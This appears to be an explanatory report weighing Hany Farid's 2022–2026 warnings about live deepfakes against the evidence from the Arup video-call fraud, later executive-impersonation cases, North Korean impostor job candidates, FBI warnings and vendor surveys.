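# Hany Farid on live deepfake impersonation in corporate fraud and hiring

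## Hany Farid and his warnings about live deepfakes, 2022 to 2026

A deepfake is an image, recording or video of a person that AI has generated or altered. Most deepfakes are made in advance and then posted or sent. A live deepfake, also called a real-time deepfake, runs during a call, so an impostor can answer questions with another person's face or voice. The main risks for companies are that a caller who looks and sounds like the finance chief orders a payment, or that a job applicant does a remote interview as somebody else. Criminals can also commit both frauds without AI, using a plausible email or a borrowed identity card, so it is hard to know how much of the damage comes from deepfakes. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who has worked on doctored images for more than 25 years, has warned about live deepfakes since 2022.

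Farid works in digital forensics, which tests whether photographs, recordings and videos are authentic. In GetReal's *30 Years of Digital Forensics*, he recalls enlarging a friend's head in Photoshop early in his time at Dartmouth College and realising that the program had created new pixels to fill the larger area. Those pixels should leave a mathematical trace, and he and a graduate student wrote code to find it. Later methods from his group measured whether the light in a picture fell consistently on everyone in it. He taught at Dartmouth from 1999 to 2019, spent seven years at the University of California, Berkeley, and returned to Dartmouth in 2026. His faculty directory entry, Dartmouth College's *Hany Farid* (2013, updated July 2026), lists him as Donald Knuth Professor of Computation and Just Communities. He also co-founded GetReal Security, formerly GetReal Labs, and was its chief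 science officer as of October 2025. Maiberg (2026), in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, still introduced him as the company's cofounder in August 2026.

GetReal sells protection against the threat that Farid describes, including software that analyses live calls. According to TechCrunch's *Has GetReal cracked the code on AI deepfakes?* (2025), the company raised $17.5 million in March 2025. Its backers include Cisco, Capital One and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm with close links to the CIA, and its customers include John Deere and Visa. Its chief executive, Matt Moynahan, told TechCrunch that "Hany can't scale", so the company had tried to build a "Hany service" in the cloud. Farid therefore has a direct commercial interest in companies believing that a face on a screen proves nothing. That interest doesn't make him wrong, but it means his word alone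 isn't enough to establish how common these attacks are.

### The kinds of impersonation

Farid (2024) gave the clearest account of the techniques in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, his written testimony for the US Senate's commerce committee. He distinguished between video that AI generates from a text prompt and video that impersonates a particular person. He described three kinds of video impersonation, as well as voice clones.

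| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Can it run live, according to the testimony? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip-sync deepfake | A video of a real person talking, and a new soundtrack | The same video, with the mouth changed to fit the new words | Not stated |
| Face swap | A video of one person, and the face of another | The same video with the other person's face, from eyebrows to chin | Yes |
| Avatar deepfake | One photograph of a person, and somebody else's movements and speech | A video in which the person in the photograph moves and talks | Not stated |
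| Voice clone | A recording of a person's voice, as short as 30 seconds | New speech in that voice | Not stated |

A lip-sync deepfake alters existing footage, so it works for an advertisement in which a film star appears to recommend a dental plan but is poorly suited to a conversation. A face swap suits a video call better because the impostor can talk on camera while the software replaces the face. An avatar deepfake also lets one person control the image of another, and it needs only a single photograph of the target. Farid called it the latest form in 2024 but did not tell the senators that it could keep up with a conversation.

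Of the three frauds against companies and banks that Farid described in the testimony, two used a synthetic voice and no video. The threat to finance departments was therefore never limited to video calls, although most of the headlines are about them.

### September 2022: surprise at the technology

Farid worried about how deepfakes could affect companies before 2022, but he described the danger of a recorded video rather than a live impersonation. In 2020, he told Knowable Magazine that if a fake video of Jeff Bezos announcing his departure from Amazon spread for even a few minutes, someone could manipulate the stock market on a scale of billions of dollars. The video would be aimed at investors, and nobody in the scheme would have to answer questions.

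By mid-2022, Farid was working on detecting deepfakes in video calls. *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* (2022) cites a June 2022 workshop paper by Gerstner and Farid on detecting live deepfakes with active illumination. This method changes the light from the caller's screen and checks whether the face in the video changes accordingly.

The public warning followed on 3 September, in Kahn's (2022) Fortune article *Business execs are facing a new threat*. Farid said he was surprised by how quickly live deepfakes had arrived and by how good they were. He knew of at least three open-source programs that could produce them. He also predicted that criminals would use them: "This is going to be like phishing scams on steroids." Phishing means tricking people into handing over money or passwords by posing as someone they trust, usually by email.

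Farid based his prediction on the quality and availability of the tools rather than on documented crimes, which were still few. The most striking case in Kahn's article came from Patrick Hillmann, the chief communications officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who said that fraudsters had used a deepfake of him on Zoom calls to cheat several cryptocurrency projects. Hillmann offered no evidence, and some experts doubted that the callers had used a deepfake. The FBI had warned in July that people could use deepfakes in video job interviews. At this stage, Farid thought an attentive person could still catch an impostor, for instance by asking the caller to shine a phone's flashlight on their face from another angle.

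Farid gave this first warning before GetReal was formally founded. GetReal's *A world of digital integrity* dates the founding to 30 November 2022, 88 days after Kahn's article. Farid says in GetReal's history that the investor Ted Schlein of Ballistic Ventures approached him in 2019 about protecting people and organisations from deepfakes. The pandemic interrupted the talks, and in 2022 Farid decided to start turning his research into products. When the company launched publicly on 27 June 2024, GetReal Labs (2024) announced that Ballistic and Farid had incubated it "over the past two years", which takes the work back to about the summer of 2022. Farid was therefore in all likelihood already preparing the company when he gave the warning, but Kahn's article identified him only as a computer scientist at Berkeley.

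Farid's observation holds whether or not he meant to sell a detector, because live face-swapping software was free to download in 2022.

### 2024: the prediction moves into the present tense

In GetReal Labs' launch announcement in June 2024, Farid said the malicious use of AI was "not futuristic". He listed things that had already occurred: a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that shook the markets, deepfakes during an election in Slovakia, and a $25 million transfer that an employee in Hong Kong made after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Only the Hong Kong fraud involved a call to a company, and it was the sort of event he had predicted two years earlier. In the same announcement, GetReal Labs offered customers real-time detection of malicious voice and video.

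In his Senate testimony five months later, Farid observed that face swaps could run in real time and that fraudsters had already taken large sums with synthetic voices and faces. He called these frauds "almost certainly the canaries in the coal mine", a fairly safe forecast that more would follow. He also made a bolder forecast about video calls in general, writing that because face swaps can run live, "you will soon not know for sure" whether the person at the other end is real.

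It is hard to say what would prove this prediction wrong, because "soon" has no date and "for sure" is an easy standard to meet. The employee in Hong Kong had not known for sure either, months before the testimony. The sentence makes most sense as a claim that doubt would spread from a few well-chosen victims to anyone who takes video calls. Read that way, it goes further than the 2022 warning. Police and insurers can try to count an increase in fraud, whereas the 2024 forecast is about whether a video call can prove identity at all.

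The biography at the start of the testimony lists Farid's Berkeley post, degrees and fellowships but leaves out GetReal, which had already announced itself in a press release that June. A senator who read only the biography would have taken him for a purely academic witness.

### October 2025: more crime, and impostor candidates

In *This Month in Generative AI*, Farid (2025) reviewed the 21 months since his first article on scams in the series. He wrote that the technology had become more realistic and easier to get, and that criminals at home and abroad had "significantly ramped up" their use of it. He also wrote that deepfake frauds against organisations were rising "across all corporate sectors".

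Nearly all of the article's claims are observations, or at least are written in the present tense, and the support for them is uneven. As evidence that the technology had improved, Farid cited Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which make recorded clips from written prompts. They are good evidence that synthetic people had become more convincing, but weaker evidence about live calls, where the software has to respond at the speed of conversation. He quoted an FBI official who saw "a troubling rise" in fraud reports involving deepfakes, but the dollar total beside the quote covers all fraud since 2020. To support the claim that corporate cases were rising, he named two frauds, the one in Hong Kong and one against a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, both of which had already been in the Senate testimony. The rise may well have been real, and the head of a forensics business hears of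 incidents that never reach the press, but readers of the article have to take it on trust.

The fraud section of the Senate testimony doesn't mention job applicants, but in October 2025 Farid devoted a paragraph to "impostor hiring", describing North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at American companies under false identities to earn money for the regime. He wrote that the workers disguise themselves by a variety of techniques, "including deepfake impersonations", which leaves open how many of them use a deepfake at all. The FBI had raised the possibility of deepfakes in job interviews more than three years earlier, so Farid was following the authorities on this point.

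Farid had also become less confident that people could spot fakes by eye. The flashlight test of 2022 assumed that a person who knew what to look for would see the fake. Now he told readers that their visual system "will not always be a reliable defense". His recommendations included GetReal's own product for analysing calls in real time and a labelling standard for digital media promoted by the Content Authenticity Initiative. Farid advises this Adobe-led group, and the article appeared on its website. He concluded that awareness, technology and policy together could still preserve authenticity.

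### June 2026: an expert stops trusting his eyes

Farid seemed less hopeful eight months later. The New York Times published a long profile of him on 14 June 2026, which PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarised the same day. According to the extract in beSpacific's *The World’s Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, he had stopped trusting his own eyes within the previous six months and was now failing his own tests. His research had already found that most people could not tell real photographs, voices and video clips from fakes, and now his training no longer protected him either. Farid's account of himself is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it counts against the idea that employees could learn to spot fakes by being taught the signs, because few people have had more practice than he has.

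Farid's forecast appears in full in theOrcasonian's *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling*: "Within a year or two, our whole visual system will be utterly useless." Unlike the "soon" of 2024, this has a deadline, somewhere between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028. Farid had just been describing how he examines images, by drawing lines for the shadows and doing geometry in his head, and was not talking about calls. Unlike with a photograph, someone on a video call can ask the other person to turn sideways or pick up a mug, which may expose a fake, but they have to decide quickly and have no chance to study the picture. The forecast may hold for calls too, but that goes beyond what he said.

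Farid spoke about calls in a Berkeley lecture that the profile describes, and UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026) reprints the passage. The reporter paraphrases him as saying that thousands of North Korean operatives were applying for remote jobs in the United States and using AI to impersonate Americans in real time on Zoom. This is stronger than the October 2025 statement because it makes deepfakes sound like the standard method rather than one technique among several. The paraphrase doesn't make clear how many of the operatives used live deepfakes, and the number could be far smaller than the total.

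Farid also told the students that a criminal with no technical skill could now pass for anyone online, using a still photograph and 10 seconds of recorded speech. He had put the length of the recording at 30 seconds in the Senate testimony and 15 in the October article. The decrease fits his general claim that impersonation keeps getting easier, but he gave the figures in passing, and they may reflect different programs or standards of quality as much as steady progress.

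Farid had lost less confidence in forensic analysis than in judging by eye, and he believed he could still solve almost any case given time. One of his methods looks for a pulse. Blood pumped by the heart changes the colour of a real face very slightly with each beat, and an AI avatar shows no such rhythm. But a fake post on social media does most of its harm within about 20 minutes, Farid said, and his analysis often arrived after that. Analysis can also come too late for an employee on a call with a supposed executive, who may already have sent the money. Farid answered "We're pretty screwed" when a student asked whether there was a solution in sight or "are we just screwed".

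In July, according to the summary of a radio interview in Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created to spot them. This need not contradict what he told the students, because an investigator with several methods and enough time can succeed where any single program fails. Farid co-founded a detection company. Warnings that people can no longer trust their eyes help to sell detection software, but admitting that the software is also becoming less reliable makes it harder to sell, which is some reason to think that he means it.

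## Payment fraud: the Arup case and others like it

Farid cited the same Hong Kong fraud in GetReal Labs' launch announcement, in his Senate testimony and in his October 2025 article. The victim was Arup, a British engineering and design company with more than 18,000 employees, which lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in January 2024. The police and the company have confirmed that the fraudsters used fake voices and images, but the best evidence suggests that they didn't use a live deepfake.

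### How the fraud worked

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The sender wanted a secret transaction carried out, Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’*. The secrecy made the employee suspicious at first, according to Estrada (2024) in *Every CFO’s worst nightmare just came true*.

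The fraudsters then invited him to a group video call, which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described as an encrypted meeting with four to six staff members. The deepfakes looked and sounded like the finance chief and several other colleagues he knew, and he stopped doubting the request. Without the call, the message might well have failed, as many phishing messages do.

The supposed finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters then sent more payment orders by instant message. They also used email and one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff to make the story more believable, The Standard reported. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over about a week. He discovered the fraud when he later spoke to head office.

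Police received a report on 29 January, according to AFP in Hong Kong Free Press, and made the case public in early February without naming the company. Arup identified itself as the company in May. Prakash reported in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024) that a spokesperson confirmed "fake voices and images were used" and said the fraudsters had not compromised any internal systems. They did not need to, because they had persuaded someone who could already authorise payments.

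Police had made no arrests when they announced the case or when Dezeen, a design magazine, covered Arup's confirmation in May. On 26 June 2024, Hong Kong's security secretary told legislators that the investigation was still open. Nobody appears to have announced an arrest or the recovery of any money since then, so the people behind the call have not had to explain in court how it worked.

### Whether the call was live

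Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent in the police force's cyber security division, gave the first account of the technique. He told the broadcaster RTHK (2024) he believed that the fraudster had "downloaded videos in advance and then used artificial intelligence to add fake voices". He told reporters that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, the security secretary's statement in June, repeats this account after nearly five months of investigation. Police believed that the fraudsters had pre-recorded the conference using public clips, and "there was actually no interaction" between them and the employee.

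Scammers can stage such a call with a lip-sync deepfake. They download real videos, alter the lip movements, add fake voices and play the result during a video chat, according to the Government Information Bureau in neighbouring Macao.

Many later accounts describe a more sophisticated fraud. Colman, who runs Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, wrote in *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* that familiar colleagues joined the call to discuss details and that the employee approved the transfers "after thorough discussion". ETC Journal (2025) called the meeting a "real-time deepfake". CPO Magazine's *Hong Kong Video Deepfake Scam Nets HK$200 Million* gives an intermediate version, in which the fraudsters used downloaded video but simulated the voices in real time. The magazine attributed this to Chan, but it doesn't fit his statement that the videos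 involved no dialogue.

The police version deserves the most weight, because the police took the victim's report and investigated it, and neither Colman nor ETC Journal gave evidence for a live exchange. RTTNews reported that the people on the call told the employee to introduce himself, which seems to suggest interaction, but a recording can include that request and a pause long enough for an answer. The one-to-one video calls are harder to explain as recordings, and some could have been live. Chan and the security secretary described only the group meeting as staged.

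To run the meeting live, the fraudsters would have needed to keep several convincing faces and voices going at once, with people behind them who knew enough about Arup to answer questions. A staged meeting would have required only public footage of a few executives, cloned voices, a script and a way to play video into a call. The fraud is therefore good evidence that a fake executive on a screen can obtain a very large payment, but weak evidence that live deepfakes were good enough to do so in January 2024, the danger Farid had described in 2022.

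A recording can't answer questions, so the fraudsters had to keep people from asking any. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the cybercrime bureau, told reporters that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them. The impostors claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they've given orders. A group meeting probably helps too, since most people in a large meeting say little and their silence doesn't seem odd. Afterwards, the fraudsters can answer questions by text without showing a face.

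A live impostor risks being asked a question they can't answer. Colman describes an attempted fraud against Ferrari in which callers used a clone of chief executive Benedetto Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The call ended after a Ferrari executive asked something that only Vigna would know.

Staging also worked more than once. On 20 May 2024, three days after Prakash's article named Arup, an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the finance chief of its UK head office. The employee then joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes, in which the impostor told them to transfer nearly HK$4 million. The Hong Kong Government told legislators that police again believed the suspect had altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

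Criminals in the city could run live deepfakes that year. The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024) covers the arrest of 27 people over a HK$360 million romance scam, in which the swindlers replaced their faces with attractive women's on video calls. This was easier than the deception at Arup, because the men had never met the women and had nothing to compare them with. An employee who knows the finance chief is harder to fool, so the Arup fraudsters may have preferred a recording they could check beforehand.

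### The earlier cases and the "canaries in the coal mine"

Farid told the Senate that the Arup fraudsters had used deepfakes to impersonate the finance chief on a video call. That wording is accurate whether the video was live or recorded. But he had warned a few pages earlier that face swaps could run in real time, and a senator could easily have taken the Hong Kong call as an example of one.

Farid presented the Arup case as the third fraud of its kind. In 2019, according to Farid, an impostor used a synthetic voice to steal $243,000 from a company in the United Kingdom. In early 2020, a bank in the United Arab Emirates lost $35 million after a phone call from a man who sounded like a company director the bank manager knew and had done business with. Farid called the three cases canaries in the coal mine, meaning that they were early warnings and other companies should expect the same.

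The evidence that the two older frauds involved AI is weaker than for Arup, where the police and the victim both confirmed the fakery. Farid told the senators that the Emirates voice later turned out to be synthetic, but not who had established this or how. He stated the use of AI in the British case as fact. Both frauds took place by telephone, and unless somebody recorded the calls, there is nothing to analyse except the victim's memory of a familiar voice, which a good mimic could also have left. Farid may know more about these cases than he put in the testimony, but they are best treated as reported voice clones.

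Farid was making a forecast that only later cases could test. Even if all three attributions are correct, three frauds in five years are too few to tell whether they were the first of many or rare events that drew attention because they were so strange. The sums don't show a trend either, since the largest loss came in 2020.

The Binance affair of 2022 should not count among those cases. Patrick Hillmann's claim that scammers had impersonated him on Zoom with a deepfake was unproven when Kahn reported it in Fortune, although security researchers thought such an incident plausible. In May 2024, Prakash, writing about Arup for the same magazine, listed Binance among the recent targets and wrote that an executive there had "revealed" the scammers' use of a "hologram" of him. Prakash gave no new evidence for the stronger wording. Anyone who counts deepfake fraud cases by press mentions will therefore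 include Binance along with Arup.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In his October 2025 essay, Farid dropped the British fraud and added no newer corporate case, although he wrote that such incidents were "not isolated". He could have cited one from Singapore. The Singapore Police Force (2025) reported that a finance director at a multinational company received a WhatsApp message on 24 March 2025 from someone posing as its chief financial officer. The impostor told him to join a video conference about restructuring the regional business and put him in touch with a supposed lawyer, who stressed confidentiality. People Matters reported that the director believed the chief executive and other senior executives were on the call. He sent more than US$499,000 on 26 March and became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million.

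He contacted his bank, and by 28 March police in Singapore and Hong Kong had traced and withheld the money. The case closely resembles Arup's, with a message from a finance chief followed by a group call full of familiar faces. The police referred to "digital manipulation", which confirms some kind of fakery but doesn't show whether the executives on screen could respond.

A much larger case reached a US court in November 2026. Prosecutors charged Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, alleging that they impersonated executives and lawyers and took about $129 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the group targeted thousands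 of companies over more than a year and a half. Victims included a Missouri hospital system that lost $4.8 million and a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026).

The alleged method began with an email to the accounts department in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential deal. In a phone or video call that followed, the group used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice "and sometimes the image". The supposed chief executive then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, who supplied the bank details. Soall allegedly played many of the lawyers himself, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" that included wording to discourage victims from talking to their colleagues. An employee who had never spoken to the lawyer had no real voice to compare with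 the caller's, so that part of the fraud hardly needed a deepfake. AI would have made the difference in the call from the supposed chief executive, and if employees could talk back during it, the group must have had a live voice clone.

These are allegations. Spanish and British authorities arrested the three between June and September, US extradition requests are pending, and Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, according to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026). If prosecutors prove their case, it will support Farid's forecast better than any fraud he has cited, because it involves an organised group using the same method against one company after another.

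The clearest allegation of a live face swap comes from a payroll fraud in which nobody impersonated an executive. The US Department of Justice alleges that senior personnel of a telecommunications company kept a former employee on the payroll for almost five years after he left and collected his salary. When human resources staff in Malaysia asked for an exit interview in 2025, the defendants allegedly recruited an impostor, who used an AI program to take on the former employee's face during a video call. A recording would have been of little use because an exit interview requires answering questions.

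By contrast, a scammer posing as the chairman of a Singapore-based company needed only a WhatsApp call to persuade its chief executive to transfer $36.3 million, more than Arup lost, for a fake acquisition, according to International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026). The caller may have used a voice clone, but the call's success doesn't prove it, since people were impersonating company bosses by telephone long before voice cloning existed.

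These frauds show that the method works on experienced finance staff as well as junior ones, and that Farid was right to expect more of it, but they don't show how common it is. The public hears mostly about frauds that succeeded, that the victim noticed and that somebody reported, and a deepfake makes any of them more newsworthy. Nobody knows how many similar calls failed because an employee rang head office. Hong Kong's police have counted deepfake frauds separately since 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024: the Arup fraud, the second fake finance chief and a gang that used face swaps to apply for loans. The legislator who had asked for the figures cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city in one year.

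## Fake job candidates and the figures on how fast the threat is growing

The Arup fraudsters had to imitate people their victim knew, but a job applicant is a stranger. An interviewer on a video call has at most a photograph to compare with the face on the screen. An impostor who applies under a false or stolen identity therefore doesn't need to look like anyone in particular and may not need a deepfake at all. Employers may also take longer to notice this fraud, since nobody has a reason to complain about an impostor who does the job well enough.

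### What impostor candidates want

The simplest motive is pay. Some applicants use deepfakes to hold several jobs at once, according to *Job applicants are using deepfake AI to trick recruiters* (Morse, 2025). The best-documented impostors are the North Korean IT workers whom Farid wrote about in October 2025. Their salaries help fund the country's weapons programmes. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that these schemes earn the regime $800 million a year. In one case, US prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans in December 2024, accusing them of bringing in at least $88 million over six years, Morse reports.

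A job also gives a fake candidate access to the employer's systems. In one scheme, according to the US Justice Department, six helpers in the United States received at least $696,000 from the IT workers they assisted. An overseas conspirator in the same scheme accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor in early 2024 and took export-controlled technical data. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) describes workers who held company code for ransom after their employers discovered them, and in some cases published it.

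### False papers, stand-ins and live deepfakes

An impostor may fake only the paperwork, using stolen personal details, an invented career and a made-up LinkedIn profile. Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence described one person who ran nine personas and used them as references for each other, according to Computer Weekly's *Meet the deepfake fraudster who applied to work at a deepfake specialist*. Once hired, a worker abroad often relies on a "laptop farm", where a helper in the United States receives the company's computer and keeps it online so that the worker seems to log in from the US.

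Fake candidates can also have someone else attend the interview. In May 2024 the FBI listed attending virtual interviews among the services that helpers in the US provide to North Korean workers. Welling and colleagues describe a variation in which the accomplice appears on camera while the real worker answers the difficult questions by phone or chat, blaming technical trouble. GetReal's Matt Moynahan told Computer Weekly that one company interviewed an African-American candidate, then an Asian person turned up as the new employee, and nobody noticed because the company was so big. Deepfake detection software would not have flagged that interview, because the video was genuine.

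Some candidates change their faces live. Dawid Moczadło, a co-founder of the data security firm Vidoc Security Lab, told Morse about a Zoom interview in which the shading on the candidate's skin shifted as he moved and the sound didn't quite match the picture. Moczadło asked him to hold a hand in front of his face, which can disrupt a face swap, but the candidate refused. Quinn's *‘Fake’ IT Workers Using Real-Time Deepfakes to Fool Interviewers* reports a similar case, possibly the same one, at a Polish AI company. Interviewers there suspected that one person was behind two deepfake candidates, because the second was much more confident in the technical interview, as if the questions were familiar.

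That case appears in research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers also tried to make a live deepfake, and someone with no experience managed it in just over an hour, using a graphics card bought almost five years earlier. In leaked data from Cutout.pro, an AI image editor, Unit 42 also found scores of email addresses probably linked to North Korean IT workers. This suggests that the workers doctor photographs, but it is far from proof that they all change their faces on calls.

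Pindrop sells software for detecting fake voices and video. Computer Weekly reports that a candidate the company calls Ivan X applied to join its deepfake detection team, and the software flagged him during the interview. Eight days later he applied again through a different recruiter, with the same name and credentials but a different face. Because the applicant was invented, the deepfake could use almost any face.

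### The FBI's warnings, 2022 to 2026

The FBI first warned about deepfake applicants on 28 June 2022, according to WilmerHale's *FBI Warns That Scammers Are Using Deepfakes to Apply for Sensitive Jobs* (2022). The FBI's *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions* reported a rise in complaints about people using deepfakes and stolen personal information to apply for remote jobs, including programming and database work. It didn't mention North Korea. The evidence of deepfakes was fairly weak. Interviewers saw lip movements that didn't match the voice, and heard coughs or sneezes that they couldn't see on screen. A bad connection can cause some of this, as can a stand-in who mouths answers while someone else speaks. The FBI itself referred only to "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes".

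By May 2024 the FBI was focusing on North Korean workers and the people in the US who helped them. Its warning that month didn't mention deepfakes, and it mentioned AI models only as something helpers bought for the workers. The FBI's clearest statement came in January 2025, when it said people had seen North Korean workers use "artificial intelligence and face-swapping technology during video job interviews", but it didn't give the number of cases.

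Farid's October 2025 paragraph on impostor hiring relied on a later FBI warning, which WaterISAC's *FBI PSA* (2025) dates to 23 July 2025. The paragraph follows the FBI's wording closely until its last sentence. The FBI (2025) wrote that the workers disguise their identities by a variety of techniques, "including leveraging U.S.-based individuals". Farid's version lists "deepfake impersonations" among the techniques and leaves out the American helpers. The FBI's text mentions AI-generated video only in a tip to have candidates wave a hand in front of their face. Farid's sentence was still true, because the January warning had reported face swaps. But he replaced the method the FBI emphasised with the one his company sells protection against, and his readers would reasonably have thought that the July warning was about deepfakes.

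The most recent warning is the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), dated 31 July. According to Baker McKenzie, the United States issued it jointly with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The countries warned that the workers use increasingly sophisticated tools such as AI to conceal their activities, according to RTHK (2026). A North Korean spokesperson replied that it was "illogical" for the country with the world's biggest cyber force to complain about threats from others. Pindrop reports that the FBI said at the time of the alert that courts had sent eight people to prison in 2026 for their part in these schemes.

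These warnings are good evidence that some impostors use live face swaps in interviews and that North Korea runs a large hiring fraud. It is much less clear how much the two overlap, and none of the FBI's warnings makes as strong a claim as the New York Times's paraphrase of Farid's Berkeley lecture.

### Counts and surveys of fake candidates

In IT Brew's *What Hany Farid knows about defending against deepfakes*, Farid said that AI-powered attacks were hitting "individuals, enterprises, governments". The article names virtual interviews as one area where these attacks have proliferated but gives no figure. Most available figures come from companies. Morse reports figures from Pindrop and Resume Genius, a careers website, and Sutherland (2026) reports GetReal's in *41% of Organizations Have Hired a Fake Candidate*. IRONSCALES, an email security company, reports its own survey in *Beyond Detection*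 (2025). Biometric Update's *Scale of deepfake hiring fraud necessitates real-time detection* repeats a forecast by the research firm Gartner.

| Who counted | Whom or what | What counted as a case | Result | Counter's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pindrop, by April 2025 | Applications for one developer job | A false identity | About 100 of 827 | Deepfake detection |
| Resume Genius, March 2025 | Hiring managers | Having met a candidate who used a deepfake in a video interview | 17% | Careers website |
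| GetReal, September 2025 | IT, security, risk and fraud leaders | Frequent deepfake or impersonation attacks | 45% | Deepfake detection |
| GetReal, September 2025 | The same leaders | Their company having hired a fraudulent candidate | 41% | Deepfake detection |
| IRONSCALES, 2025 | Security and IT leaders | At least one "deepfake-related incident" in 12 months | 85% | Email security |
| Gartner, forecast for 2028 | Candidate profiles worldwide | A fake profile | One in four | Research and advice |

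The 12% figure is a share of applications, the 17% a share of managers and the 41% a share of security leaders, and only the 17% is limited to deepfakes. The three figures therefore can't be read as a rising trend.

Morse's article and Computer Weekly give different versions of Pindrop's count. In Morse's article, about 100 of the 827 applicants (12%) used fake identities. Computer Weekly reports that Pindrop received more than 800 applications, looked closely at 300 and found over 100 fabricated identities among those. If Pindrop never examined the other 500 or so, 12% is a minimum. If it picked the 300 because they looked suspicious, a third is far too high an estimate for all applicants. We can't tell from either version how many applicants used a deepfake on a call, since "fabricated" also covers AI-written CVs and false credentials.

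Pindrop's chief executive, Vijay Balasubramaniyan, thinks other employers have the same problem and find fewer fakes because they aren't looking. This is plausible, but one remote developer job at a detection company is a poor sample of the labour market, and employers' experiences differ. A startup founder told Fortune that about 95% of the CVs he received came from North Koreans posing as Americans. Balasubramaniyan also has a commercial interest, because his company sells detection software. When he demonstrated a test version to Computer Weekly, it wrongly flagged his own public relations representative as a fake.

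Resume Genius doesn't sell deepfake detection, and its survey asked a relevant question, but the answers depend on what managers noticed. Managers won't notice a good deepfake, and they may mistake a candidate with a poor webcam for one. The survey also counts a manager who met one suspected deepfake among hundreds of applicants the same as one who meets them every week, so 17% of managers could correspond to a tiny share of candidates. Morse doesn't give the sample size.

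According to BriefGlance's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2025), GetReal surveyed more than 600 people in September 2025 and published the results on 11 December. Biometric Update's *Deepfake penetration outpacing security preparedness* covered the results in May 2026, which can make the survey look more recent than it is. The 45% figure includes impersonation attempts as well as deepfakes, so an ordinary phone call from someone posing as an IT technician could count.

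According to Biometric Update, the 41% is the share of organisations with at least 1,000 employees that had hired "a fake job candidate or imposter", whether or not AI was involved. A company counts if it made even one such hire, and large companies hire many people. Sutherland reports that only 35% of respondents listed fake candidates as a primary concern. GetReal sees the gap between the two figures as a sign of complacency, but it could also mean that many of these hires did little damage.

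Two surveys do compare one period with another. ITPro's *Organizations warned of "significant lag" in deepfake protection investment* reports that IRONSCALES's 85% was 10% higher than the year before. However, IRONSCALES counts "basic image alterations and doctored emails" as deepfake-related incidents, so the result is close to meaningless as a measure of fake people on calls. SAS's *Study*, a 2026 survey by a company that sells fraud-detection software, found that 77% of anti-fraud professionals had seen deepfake social engineering (tricking people with fake media) increase over two years. Of these surveys, it offers the most direct support for Farid's claim of growth. But it measures only whether professionals believe the threat is growing, not by how much, and people who have read two years of headlines about deepfakes may well report more of them.

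The security company CrowdStrike has the closest thing to a real time series, because it counts cases it has investigated. According to Morse, it responded to more than 300 incidents involving a North Korean group called Famous Chollima in 2024, and more than 40% of them, or at least 120, came from IT workers hired under false identities. Biometric Update later reported that CrowdStrike had counted more than 320 incidents of North Korean remote job fraud in a year. If CrowdStrike counted the same thing both times, the cases more than doubled. Welling and colleagues, citing unnamed "threat intelligence groups", give an even larger rise of 220% in 12 months in the number of companies infiltrated. These figures are fair evidence that North Korean hiring fraud grew, whether or not it involved deepfakes, although investigations could also have increased because CrowdStrike had more customers or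 companies became more suspicious.

Gartner's "one in four by 2028" is a forecast. Computer Weekly reports that a quarter of candidate profiles "will be" fake, while Biometric Update reports that a quarter of candidates "could be". A fake profile needn't involve a deepfake, but Computer Weekly also says that American recruiters would face between 45 and 90 million deepfake candidate profiles in 2025 alone. The arithmetic appears to start with five million hires a month, or 60 million a year. Three to six interviews per hire gives 180 to 360 million interviews, and a quarter of those is 45 to 90 million. This calculation applies a forecast for 2028 to 2025, and counts every interview as a separate profile and every fake as a deepfake.

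### What the FBI's loss totals include

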